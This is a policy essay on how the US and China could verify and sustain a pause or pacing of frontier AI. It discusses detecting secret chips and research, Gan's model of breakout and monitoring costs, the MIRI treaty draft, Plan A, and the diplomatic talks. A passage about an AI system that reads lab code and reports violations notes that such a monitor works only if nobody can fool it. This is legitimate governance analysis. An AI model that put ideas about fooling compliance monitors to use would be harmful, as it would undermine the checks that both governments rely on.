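Inspectors would find it very hard to detect small experiments. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of the methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP, which is a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs. Scher knows of no reliable way to detect clusters that small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail at a larger scale, and testing them properly takes more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

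One of his more promising suggestions is to check the code of any training run on registered chips for methods unknown when the agreement began. A secret team that invented a new method might then be unable to use it on the largest machines, though it could still use it in a secret data centre if it had one.

Other mechanisms rely on people. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and offer asylum to their families. Inspectors could interview researchers or work permanently inside the main companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though no member has done so.

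Inspectors who read a company's code would also learn its secrets. Scher suggests that an AI system could read the code instead and report only violations. This would help with the trade-off between proving compliance and exposing secrets that Coe and Vaynman describe, provided that nobody could fool the system and both sides could confirm that it had been given all the code.

Scher guesses that merely making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a 90 per cent drop in effort would turn a threefold yearly gain into one of about 12 per cent, which would take more than six years to offset a halving of compute, instead of 7.6 months. The guess is speculative, and progress might slow by less if the remaining researchers were the best ones. A ban would also deter companies and universities much more than a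 government with a secret programme, the violator a rival would fear most.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and remains uncertain whether verification would work overall. For now a secret programme needs both chips and skilled people, any of whom might talk. If AI systems learn to do most of the research, a secret programme will need only the chips, leaving far fewer people to interview or to blow the whistle.

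## Who gains if frontier AI is paused at its present level

If states paused AI development instead of reducing it, negotiators would not have to define what counts as half of a model's capability. They would still face the old dispute over who benefits from a freeze. Chinese critics complain that slowing down now would preserve the American lead, while American critics say it would let China catch up. The dispute intensified in the second half of 2026, when people inside the leading AI companies began asking for ways to slow the whole industry.

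### The calls for pacing

In July, more than 1,200 employees of those companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacked the tools to control the speed of progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, according to Fortune (2026). They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that any company would put itself at a disadvantage by slowing down alone.

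The signatories left the meaning of "pacing" open. IFP, an American think tank, suggests a narrow meaning, in which the government would decide which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff into safety research or into serving customers. Under this proposal, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

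In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, proposed a three-part plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and said that pacing does not mean halting training.

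He also wanted the United States to keep its lead. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he backed limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against copying American models through distillation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits.

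The US government rejected a general slowdown. The day after the September essay, President Trump said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge over China if it had a moratorium. The White House later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended something like Amodei's first step, as he notes, but neither measure limits how fast AI is developed.

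### Two opposite complaints

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while restricting its chips and openly trying to widen the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the state-backed Global Times that a leader struggling to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

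Xiang's objection is strong. Amodei proposed a slowdown for both countries together with chip controls that bind only China, and he said plainly that the United States should stay ahead. IFP also combines pacing with recommendations to extend the American lead. Ma's position is less consistent, because he also predicted that no company would really slow down, and if American companies keep going, there is no pause to hold China back.

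Trump, Johnson and commentators such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, make the opposite complaint, that a slowdown would help China. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone. He suggested using export controls to build a lead and then using part of it for safety work, for instance six months out of two years. The complaint applies to his first two steps, which do not bind China, but much less to a pause that both countries observe and verify.

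American companies have the same quarrel among themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for slowing it.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the lead in months rest mostly on judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses four to eight months in a worked example. Epoch AI puts the gap between the best open and closed models at four months. This is a rough substitute for the lead, since several of the strongest open models are Chinese, but companies in both countries may have better unreleased models. Qi cites Stanford University's finding that the best American models outperform the best Chinese ones by 2.7 per cent, a figure that does not translate into months.

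The American lead in computing power is clearer. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American compute at ten times China's. Anthropic cites an estimate, reported by The Decoder, that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would supply 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic says Chinese companies stay close partly by using smuggled chips and renting data centres abroad.

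A two-year American lead over China would leave plenty of time for safety work, but a six-month lead would not, unless China also had to slow down or depended heavily on American advances.

### How a pause changes the time to respond

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The pause begins when AI can automate AI engineering, which may not have happened yet. Gan took several inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He offers his result as a test for agreements like Plan A, the group's proposal for a long pause between the United States and China.

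The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader's advances. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. If the gap starts at 100 points and the leader halts while the follower keeps going, diffusion at first closes 10.6 points a month and the follower's own research about 2.4, so diffusion supplies about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Once the gap is down to 50 points, diffusion closes only 5.3 points a month. The follower therefore slows as it catches up, and needs 12 months to reach a leader that was only six months ahead.

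Suppose both sides pause but keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months, so after two years each side has 16 times as much. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower that started cheating then would do its own research four times as fast as at the start. It would close about 9.7 points a month instead of 2.4 and catch up in 5.74 months.

The pause therefore preserves the leader's advantage in capability, as the Chinese critics say, but it also shortens the time the leader has to respond to a breakout, as the American critics fear.

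### When monitoring costs too much

Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing whether or not the other pauses, so both race.

If inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. The response window starts when the secret advance does, so inspectors must detect the advance and the leader must restart before the window closes. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same 32 per cent. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each side than racing, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5.

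| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of preventing a secret advance rises to 1.5 when the pause has lasted 18.9 months and the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, the cost exceeds the value of cooperation.

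The 32 per cent standard is very low, because a cheater would still succeed about two times in three. Real governments would probably want better than even odds of catching a breakout in time. But a government that insisted on just even odds would already need monitoring that costs 1.56 from the first day, so it would refuse to join.

The date also depends heavily on the other inputs:

| Version of the model | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Shortest catch-up time that works, in months | Agreement holds until month |
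|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 12.0 | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 12.0 | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 12.0 | 13.79 | Never starts |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 12.0 | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research twice as fast | 9.1 | 6.89 | 8.0 |
| Follower with the leader's compute | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never starts |

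With matched safety research, the follower commits to as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors also check this. This makes a pause less likely to end in catastrophe, so both sides value it more and will give up more to protect it. With monitoring at half the cost, the planned 36-month length of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months. At that limit, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

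A follower with as much compute as the leader learns little from the leader and does not slow down as it closes the gap. Halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement between the two start, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

### What Gan assumes

Gan says that his numbers describe a scenario. He chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and he assumes that compute doubles every six months. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The 81 per cent is the value that makes those two figures consistent, so it is not independent evidence for the 12 months. In a simpler version of the model, a lag of four months implies that diffusion supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress, and eight months implies 58 per cent.

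Researchers could try to measure diffusion directly. mtslive, in *America First*, asks how much of each new foreign model comes from capabilities American companies have already made public. If most of it does, slowing American companies alone might slow everyone and preserve the American lead. If Chinese companies mostly rely on their own research, the American critics have a much better case.

The main example probably understates China's own research. Gan's follower does research at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which under his square-root rule corresponds to having 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. If China has a tenth of American compute, the same rule puts its research at about 32 per cent of American speed. With the lag still at six months, the agreement would then fail somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8.

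Gan also assumes, in the American critics' favour, that the leader loses its position once the follower passes the frozen frontier. But even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months, the leader would still be the first to build, in month 39.6, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A Chinese breakout would therefore be decisive only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself.

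The follower also has to worry about the leader cheating, but Gan fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement fails after 12.4 months instead of 18.9. This is a serious problem for China, because the US would have far more chips to use in a breakout.

The payoffs are also based on lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At 80 per cent, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and rising monitoring costs end the agreement at month 10.4.

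### What could make a pause last longer

The most direct remedy is to cap compute as well as training. Gan tests only faster growth, and finds that the agreement fails at month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months. In his equations, a cap would keep the catch-up time at 12 months while both sides observed it, or at about 15 months if a cheater could not add chips either. But algorithmic progress could undo much of this gain. Compute that doubles every six months quadruples in a year. If secret or permitted research also tripled efficiency each year, a cheater's effective compute would grow twelvefold in a year without a cap and threefold with one.

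The United States would give up more chips than China under a cap, because it has received about seven times as much new AI compute since 2022. Its companies would also lose the sales they expected to make with those chips. China would have to stop expanding the chip industry it is building to escape American export controls, while it still had perhaps a tenth of American compute. It would have good reason to say that the cap made the American lead permanent, and might demand a higher cap or an end to export controls in return.

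Cheaper monitoring would help both sides, and the United States could start developing it without a treaty. IFP recommends prizes for verification technology and a data centre built so that outsiders can check everything it does. Each side would give up some secrecy by using the technology. China might have to reveal its smuggled chips, and American companies might expose their training methods. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, so his model leaves out the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

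Gan assumes that the follower otherwise learns about safety at half the leader's rate, so matched safety research would cost the follower more. The leader could reduce that cost by sharing its methods, but some of them might also help the follower build more capable systems. Checking the safety work also costs money, and the gain disappears if these checks raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

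The leader could also prepare to restart quickly, since each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Keeping chips and research teams ready for this would be expensive, and the follower might see it as preparation for a breakout.

Export controls and better protection of American research, roughly the measures that Amodei and IFP recommend, would give the leader more time. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. But Gan holds the follower's payoffs fixed. China would probably value an agreement less if it came with tighter controls, so measures that make a pause safer for the United States could make China less willing to join.

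Governments could also agree to shorter pauses. In Gan's main example, a pause of just under 12 months would end before the follower could catch up, even if it cheated and inspectors never noticed. If compute kept growing and the governments renewed the pause after confirming that neither had cheated, the second pause could last about 8.6 months and the third about 6.5. The leader would still risk losing most of its lead before each check, and the follower would have to open its data centres to inspectors again at every renewal.

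## Draft schedules that exchange transparency for restraint in AI

Two drafts describe step by step how the United States and China could get from an AI race to limits that each can check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a treaty text written for MIRI. The other draft is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Both groups want to postpone superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and both would have the two governments open their data centres to each other. The MIRI treaty would then stop progress until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. Under Plan A, development would resume within a few years, in public and at an agreed pace.

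### What the MIRI treaty would forbid

The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to an international technical body, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted. Sixteen H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to reach that threshold, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed it by accident.

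Companies had already gone well past the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Under the treaty, people could keep using these models and could retrain them with up to 10²³ FLOP. The treaty would therefore freeze capability at about its present level by forbidding new training runs as large as those the leading companies have already completed.

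Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. This seems too pessimistic, because American companies would keep the better models and Chinese companies could not legally train new ones to match them. The United States would instead lose the chance to get further ahead.

The treaty also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, since better methods would soon make a limit on FLOP ineffective. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

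If a state broke the rules, the others would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The treaty would oblige the target not to retaliate, but that promise is hard to believe between two nuclear powers.

The exit clause has a similar weakness. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build powerful AI would have a strong incentive to ignore these requirements. Scher and colleagues mention alternatives that depend less on goodwill, such as switches inside data centres that let each government permanently shut down the other's chips.

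### Finding the chips, largest clusters first

As in the plan Barnett describes, chip clusters above a certain size would have to be in monitored data centres. The treaty draws the line at the computing power of 16 H100s. An appendix to the treaty sets deadlines by size:

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
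| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadline for each cluster size falls at about the time a cluster of that size, running at full speed, could finish a forbidden run started on the first day. Real training is slower, so inspectors would have some margin. Most chips are in large clusters, which have the earliest deadlines, so most of the world's AI compute would come under monitoring within days.

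The weak point is that owners can link small clusters. Ten linked clusters of 99 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, but inspectors might not register them until the second year. The treaty counts linked chips as one cluster, but this helps only if somebody discovers the link.

The draft also sets conflicting deadlines. Article V gives states 120 days to register and move every covered cluster, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest. The appendix's deadline is more realistic, and the delay does little harm as long as the small clusters stay separate.

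### Disclosure before limits

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign such a treaty soon. They describe a hypothetical six-stage path by which the two countries might reach one, but they do not present it as a recommendation.

In stage one, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI and promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries would begin tracking chips and research and publishing limited figures.

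In stage two, officials would set up secure communication channels. Once a year, each government would confidentially tell the other about its most consequential AI systems, including their capabilities, hardware and data centre locations. Neither would share model weights or algorithms. Each side would also give notice of very large training runs.

In stage three, the two governments would negotiate the limits and test ways to check how chips are used. The treaty would take effect in stage four. In stage five, researchers would work on making superintelligence safe, and governments would prepare for its effects on jobs and the distribution of power. No one would build it until stage six.

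The path has no dates and no stated conditions for moving to the next stage. This is understandable for steps that come before a treaty, but either government could stay in stage two indefinitely, collecting information about the other while training whatever it liked.

### The order of steps in Plan A

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The project thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, and *AI 2040* describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay it until 2040. It assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else behave as they normally would. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

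The deal comes in the late 2020s, after several alarming advances in AI. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips by telling the few companies that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers. They also declare their existing chips and help each other locate them. Each side's chips then go into data centres that the other can inspect, and all new training stops for a while. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment could be ready in one or two years.

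In the early 2030s the companies start training again under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and at the same rate. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, the large training centres would have to publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, though the weights would stay secret. In the mid-2030s training pauses again, at about the level of the most gifted humans, while huge numbers of these AIs work on making their successors safe.

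Each side builds its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, to discourage either from leaving the deal. In the scenario, China's are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American forces could quickly take the Chinese centres, so China would destroy its chips first, and the United States would likewise destroy its own in Mongolia. The scenario's term for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

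Alexander gives several reasons against simply stopping for fifty years. Agreements break down, he argues, citing New START and the Iran nuclear deal. Training also gets cheaper, so a few scattered machines might eventually be enough for it. His examples are somewhat pessimistic, since the INF ban lasted 31 years and the ban on chemical weapons is still in force. But neither missiles nor nerve agents became easier to make nearly as fast as AI does.

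He also worries about hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

For China, 98.5 per cent looks optimistic. Smugglers had probably brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If inspectors had missed only a tenth of them, the missed chips would have made up about 4 per cent of the Chinese stock, enough to repeat one of today's largest training runs in about six weeks. Those chips will be a much smaller share of the total by the late 2020s, but as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that its authors disagreed among themselves about secret projects and are still very uncertain.

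### Both schedules step by step

| Step | What each side reveals | What it gives up | What it could still do if the other cheated | Any limit on AI development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, stage 1 | Limited figures on chips and research | Some uses of AI, by promise | Everything it could do before | No |
| MIRI, stage 2 | Major systems, data-centre sites, large training runs | Secrecy | Keep racing, though its rival knows its sites | No |
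| MIRI, stage 3 | How its chips are used, in trials | Nothing binding | Stop talking and keep racing | No |
| MIRI, stages 4 and 5 | All large clusters, plus code and data for medium-sized runs | Large training runs and much AI research | Restart training, impose sanctions, or attack | Yes |
| MIRI, stage 6 | Presumably the same | Control over the pace of the final steps | Depends on rules not yet written | Yes, loosening |
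| Plan A, new chips | Factory output and customers | Free choice of buyers | Use the chips it already has | No |
| Plan A, existing chips | Where about 98.5 per cent of them are | Secrecy | Keep racing with all its chips | No |
| Plan A, halt | What its chips are doing | New training | Restart training with the same chips | Yes |
| Plan A, resumption | Research methods | Trade secrets, and any AI above the ceiling | Use its rival's published methods, or force the destruction of both sides' new chips | Yes, loosening |
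| Plan A, later pause | The same | AI beyond the best human level | Restart with far more chips and better AI | Yes |

In both schedules, transparency comes before restraint. Under the MIRI path, three stages pass before anyone has to limit training. Under Plan A, the governments agree on the whole deal first, so the gap between disclosing their chips and halting training could be short. Plan A is closer to the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union revealed its missile bases only after both sides had promised to eliminate the missiles.

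The 1961 principles would rule out any step that gives one side a military advantage. MIRI's stage one easily meets this test. Stage two is harder on China, because outsiders know less about its data centres and because its declaration would have to include smuggled chips or be false. China would give up less secrecy than this suggests, since intelligence agencies can probably already find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a list of smaller sites would still help someone planning sabotage.

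Stage four would preserve the American lead in existing models. It would also leave the United States with perhaps ten times as much compute, which would let it break out faster. A data centre with 100,000 chips could match today's largest training runs about a month after its owner expelled the inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that a country would need a decade or more to rebuild if everyone scrapped the chips and the factories, but they kept the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

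Joint control of new chips, the opening step of Plan A, would give China a say over who buys from factories in Taiwan and the United States, whereas now it has to get around American export controls. In return, American inspectors could enter the Chinese factories that are meant to make those controls irrelevant. The United States would probably give up more, but it would also learn much more than it knows now.

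Publishing research helps the side that is behind. Chinese companies would no longer have to work out how American models were made, and the equal ceiling would stop American companies from using their larger stock of chips to pull away. Alexander says openly that an enforced tie would suit China, which is the authors' main reason for expecting China to sign. The step fails the 1961 rule unless the United States values safety enough to consider losing its lead a fair exchange.

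The later pause is the riskiest step for both sides. By then each would have many times more chips, and in Gan's model, growing compute steadily shortens the time to respond to a breakout. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers a version that restricts the supply of chips and lets research continue, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. It would also avoid building up the stock of chips that makes a late breakdown dangerous.

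The two groups disagree most about research. MIRI would ban the most dangerous kinds, while Plan A would publish nearly everything the training centres do, though it also tries to slow the search for better methods. One critic of Plan A wanted to stop researchers from sharing advances and to station Chinese officials permanently in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that if both governments then learned of a very efficient method, each could run it in secret. Publishing the method wouldn't solve this problem, because everyone else could then use it too. MIRI's ban would be better if it worked, but a small secret team would be very hard to catch.

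### Who settles a dispute under Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, calls the plan half a deal because the plan explains in detail how the two countries would monitor each other's chips, but not how they would decide what the chips may be used for.

The critic's main example comes from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators want to allow it. American regulators want to ban it, because a model that learns after release could pick up abilities nobody has tested. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critic objects that governments sign agreements to avoid this kind of contest, and that they would hardly put much of their economies at a rival's mercy without a way to settle disputes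 short of destroying everything.

One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure. He argued that even without one, open research and the threat to each other's chips would be better than the present race. That may be true, but it doesn't address the objection that governments would refuse to sign.

Plan A could borrow a rule from the MIRI draft that keeps existing limits in force unless both countries agree to change them, so a disagreement leads to delay instead of a crisis. A government could abuse such a rule by blocking a harmless method just because its rival found it first. The American outline of 1962 tried to limit a similar problem by letting one state's objection extend a stage by only three months, though the dispute then went to the Security Council.

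The critic makes a stronger point about the threat to destroy compute. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight. Nothing comparable would show that an AI project had become dangerous, and experts would probably disagree about whether one had. A government might also carry out the threat for unrelated reasons. For instance, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips.

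### Whether either government could do it

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats each country as a single person. In the scenario, an alarmed president quickly brings the AI companies into line and commits the country for a decade. In reality, the laboratories and data centres are private property, Congress controls laws and budgets, and courts decide what the government may take. Friedman also thinks the plan ignores the possibility that AI would concentrate power further in China's Party-state.

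One possible reply is that the scenario assumes wise American decisions on purpose, to show what a good policy would achieve. That answers the criticism that it is a bad forecast, but a government that wanted to follow it would still need the powers it lacks.

Scher and colleagues offer a more practical answer. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 that made private companies comply, and the Constitution lets the government take property for public use if it pays compensation. But the American record under the convention also supports Friedman. Congress and local opposition helped delay the destruction of chemical weapons that the government already owned until more than eleven years after the final deadline.

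Whether China would want the deal is also uncertain. The critic who called it half a deal puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. A confident government might not believe it needed one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid defeat. The author replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. This is plausible, but it means the two governments may never want one at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union had that problem with the nuclear freeze, which each proposed when the other was about to build more.

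The same critic fears surveillance, because if most business and politics runs on AI, governments that can read what passes through every large data centre can read nearly everything. Under the plan, some consumer services would keep no records, but the critic sees little to stop the two governments from dropping this promise together. The author answered that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use. The author also argued that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI, but neither answer gives the public a way to enforce its privacy.

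### Chips in exchange for promises

China would probably ask for better access to American chips as part of any bargain. The MIRI draft partly allows for this, since its export controls mainly target states outside the agreement. Dodge and Hochberg, who want the United States to keep denying China advanced chips, would presumably refuse.

In the early stages, the United States would be right to refuse to relax its chip controls in return for a declaration on responsible AI. It could not check whether the other side was honoring the declaration, and any chips already sold would keep working after the promise lapsed.

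The case for refusal is weaker once monitoring works. Chips in an inspected data centre are less dangerous than chips that smugglers have scattered around the country. Under Plan A, China's new chips would also be in Canada, where American forces could reach them. The United States could therefore offer chips in small batches, releasing each one only after inspectors had accounted for the last. If some went missing, it would have lost one batch and could stop.

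### Loosening the limits later

Both drafts would eventually let development continue, which raises the question of when. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement like MIRI's, with a ceiling on training compute that the members raise in steps. He studies what he calls relaxation conditions, which must be met before the ceiling goes up. Raising the ceiling far enough would in effect end the agreement.

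Earlier treaties offer little help. Finke examined eight cases, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agreements on the ozone layer. None sets out specific conditions for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly deal with states that want to leave early.

He judges possible conditions by four standards:

- accuracy, meaning that the condition is met only when AI really has become safe enough
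- respect for each state's freedom to change its mind
- verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met
- precedent in earlier treaties

He ranks them in that order, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but not very accurate, because AI would not become safe on a particular day. Companies that expected the limit to end could also prepare to speed up development as soon as it did. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but the governments might disagree with it or weigh risks such as unemployment differently. They could instead give the panel a list of technical problems that must be solved first, as mathematicians have done with prize problems. Companies would have a strong incentive to meet the wording of the list, whether or not the danger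 had passed.

Finke recommends combining these ideas. The limit would hold for a fixed period, during which a new organisation set up at the start would work out the conditions for safe development. This is sensible, because nobody can write good conditions today. But it postpones the hardest part of the negotiation, and a government might fear that the organisation would never be satisfied. The negotiators of 1961 left a similar question open when they required a decision before each new stage without saying who would make it.

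States could still leave in extraordinary circumstances. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, the members would have time to respond. MIRI's 12-month notice period would be too long for that, but would give the remaining members more time to prepare for a breakout by the departing state. The right period depends on whether members are more worried about a country outside the agreement or a member that leaves it.

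Because training methods keep improving, the members' first decision might be whether to lower the ceiling, but Finke's conditions deal only with raising it. MIRI's 30-day emergency changes are meant for such cases, but either government could let them lapse.

### The official talks

Official diplomacy has not gone nearly this far. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). On the MIRI path, a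 channel like this belongs to stage two, and limits would come only in stage four.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues for starting smaller, with officials discussing a short list of narrowly defined risks that engineers can treat as technical problems. Each side would choose which methods and tools to share. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might follow once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Export controls and joint regulation would stay in separate talks.

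Under this approach, nobody has to go first. A government that explains how it tests a model for dangerous behaviour loses little if the other side gives nothing back. The approach also has some precedent. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors observe its military exercises, a year before it agreed to open its missile bases. But that worked under a Soviet leader who already wanted large cuts, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown a comparable wish to limit AI.

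According to Scher and colleagues, the baseline will be harder to establish the longer governments wait, because chips keep spreading and governments may start to build secret data centres. Technical talks could help if they covered equipment for checking what chips are doing. The proposals from MIRI and the AI Futures Project both depend on such equipment. The two countries could test it together in a small data centre built for the purpose, without opening any of their own to each other.
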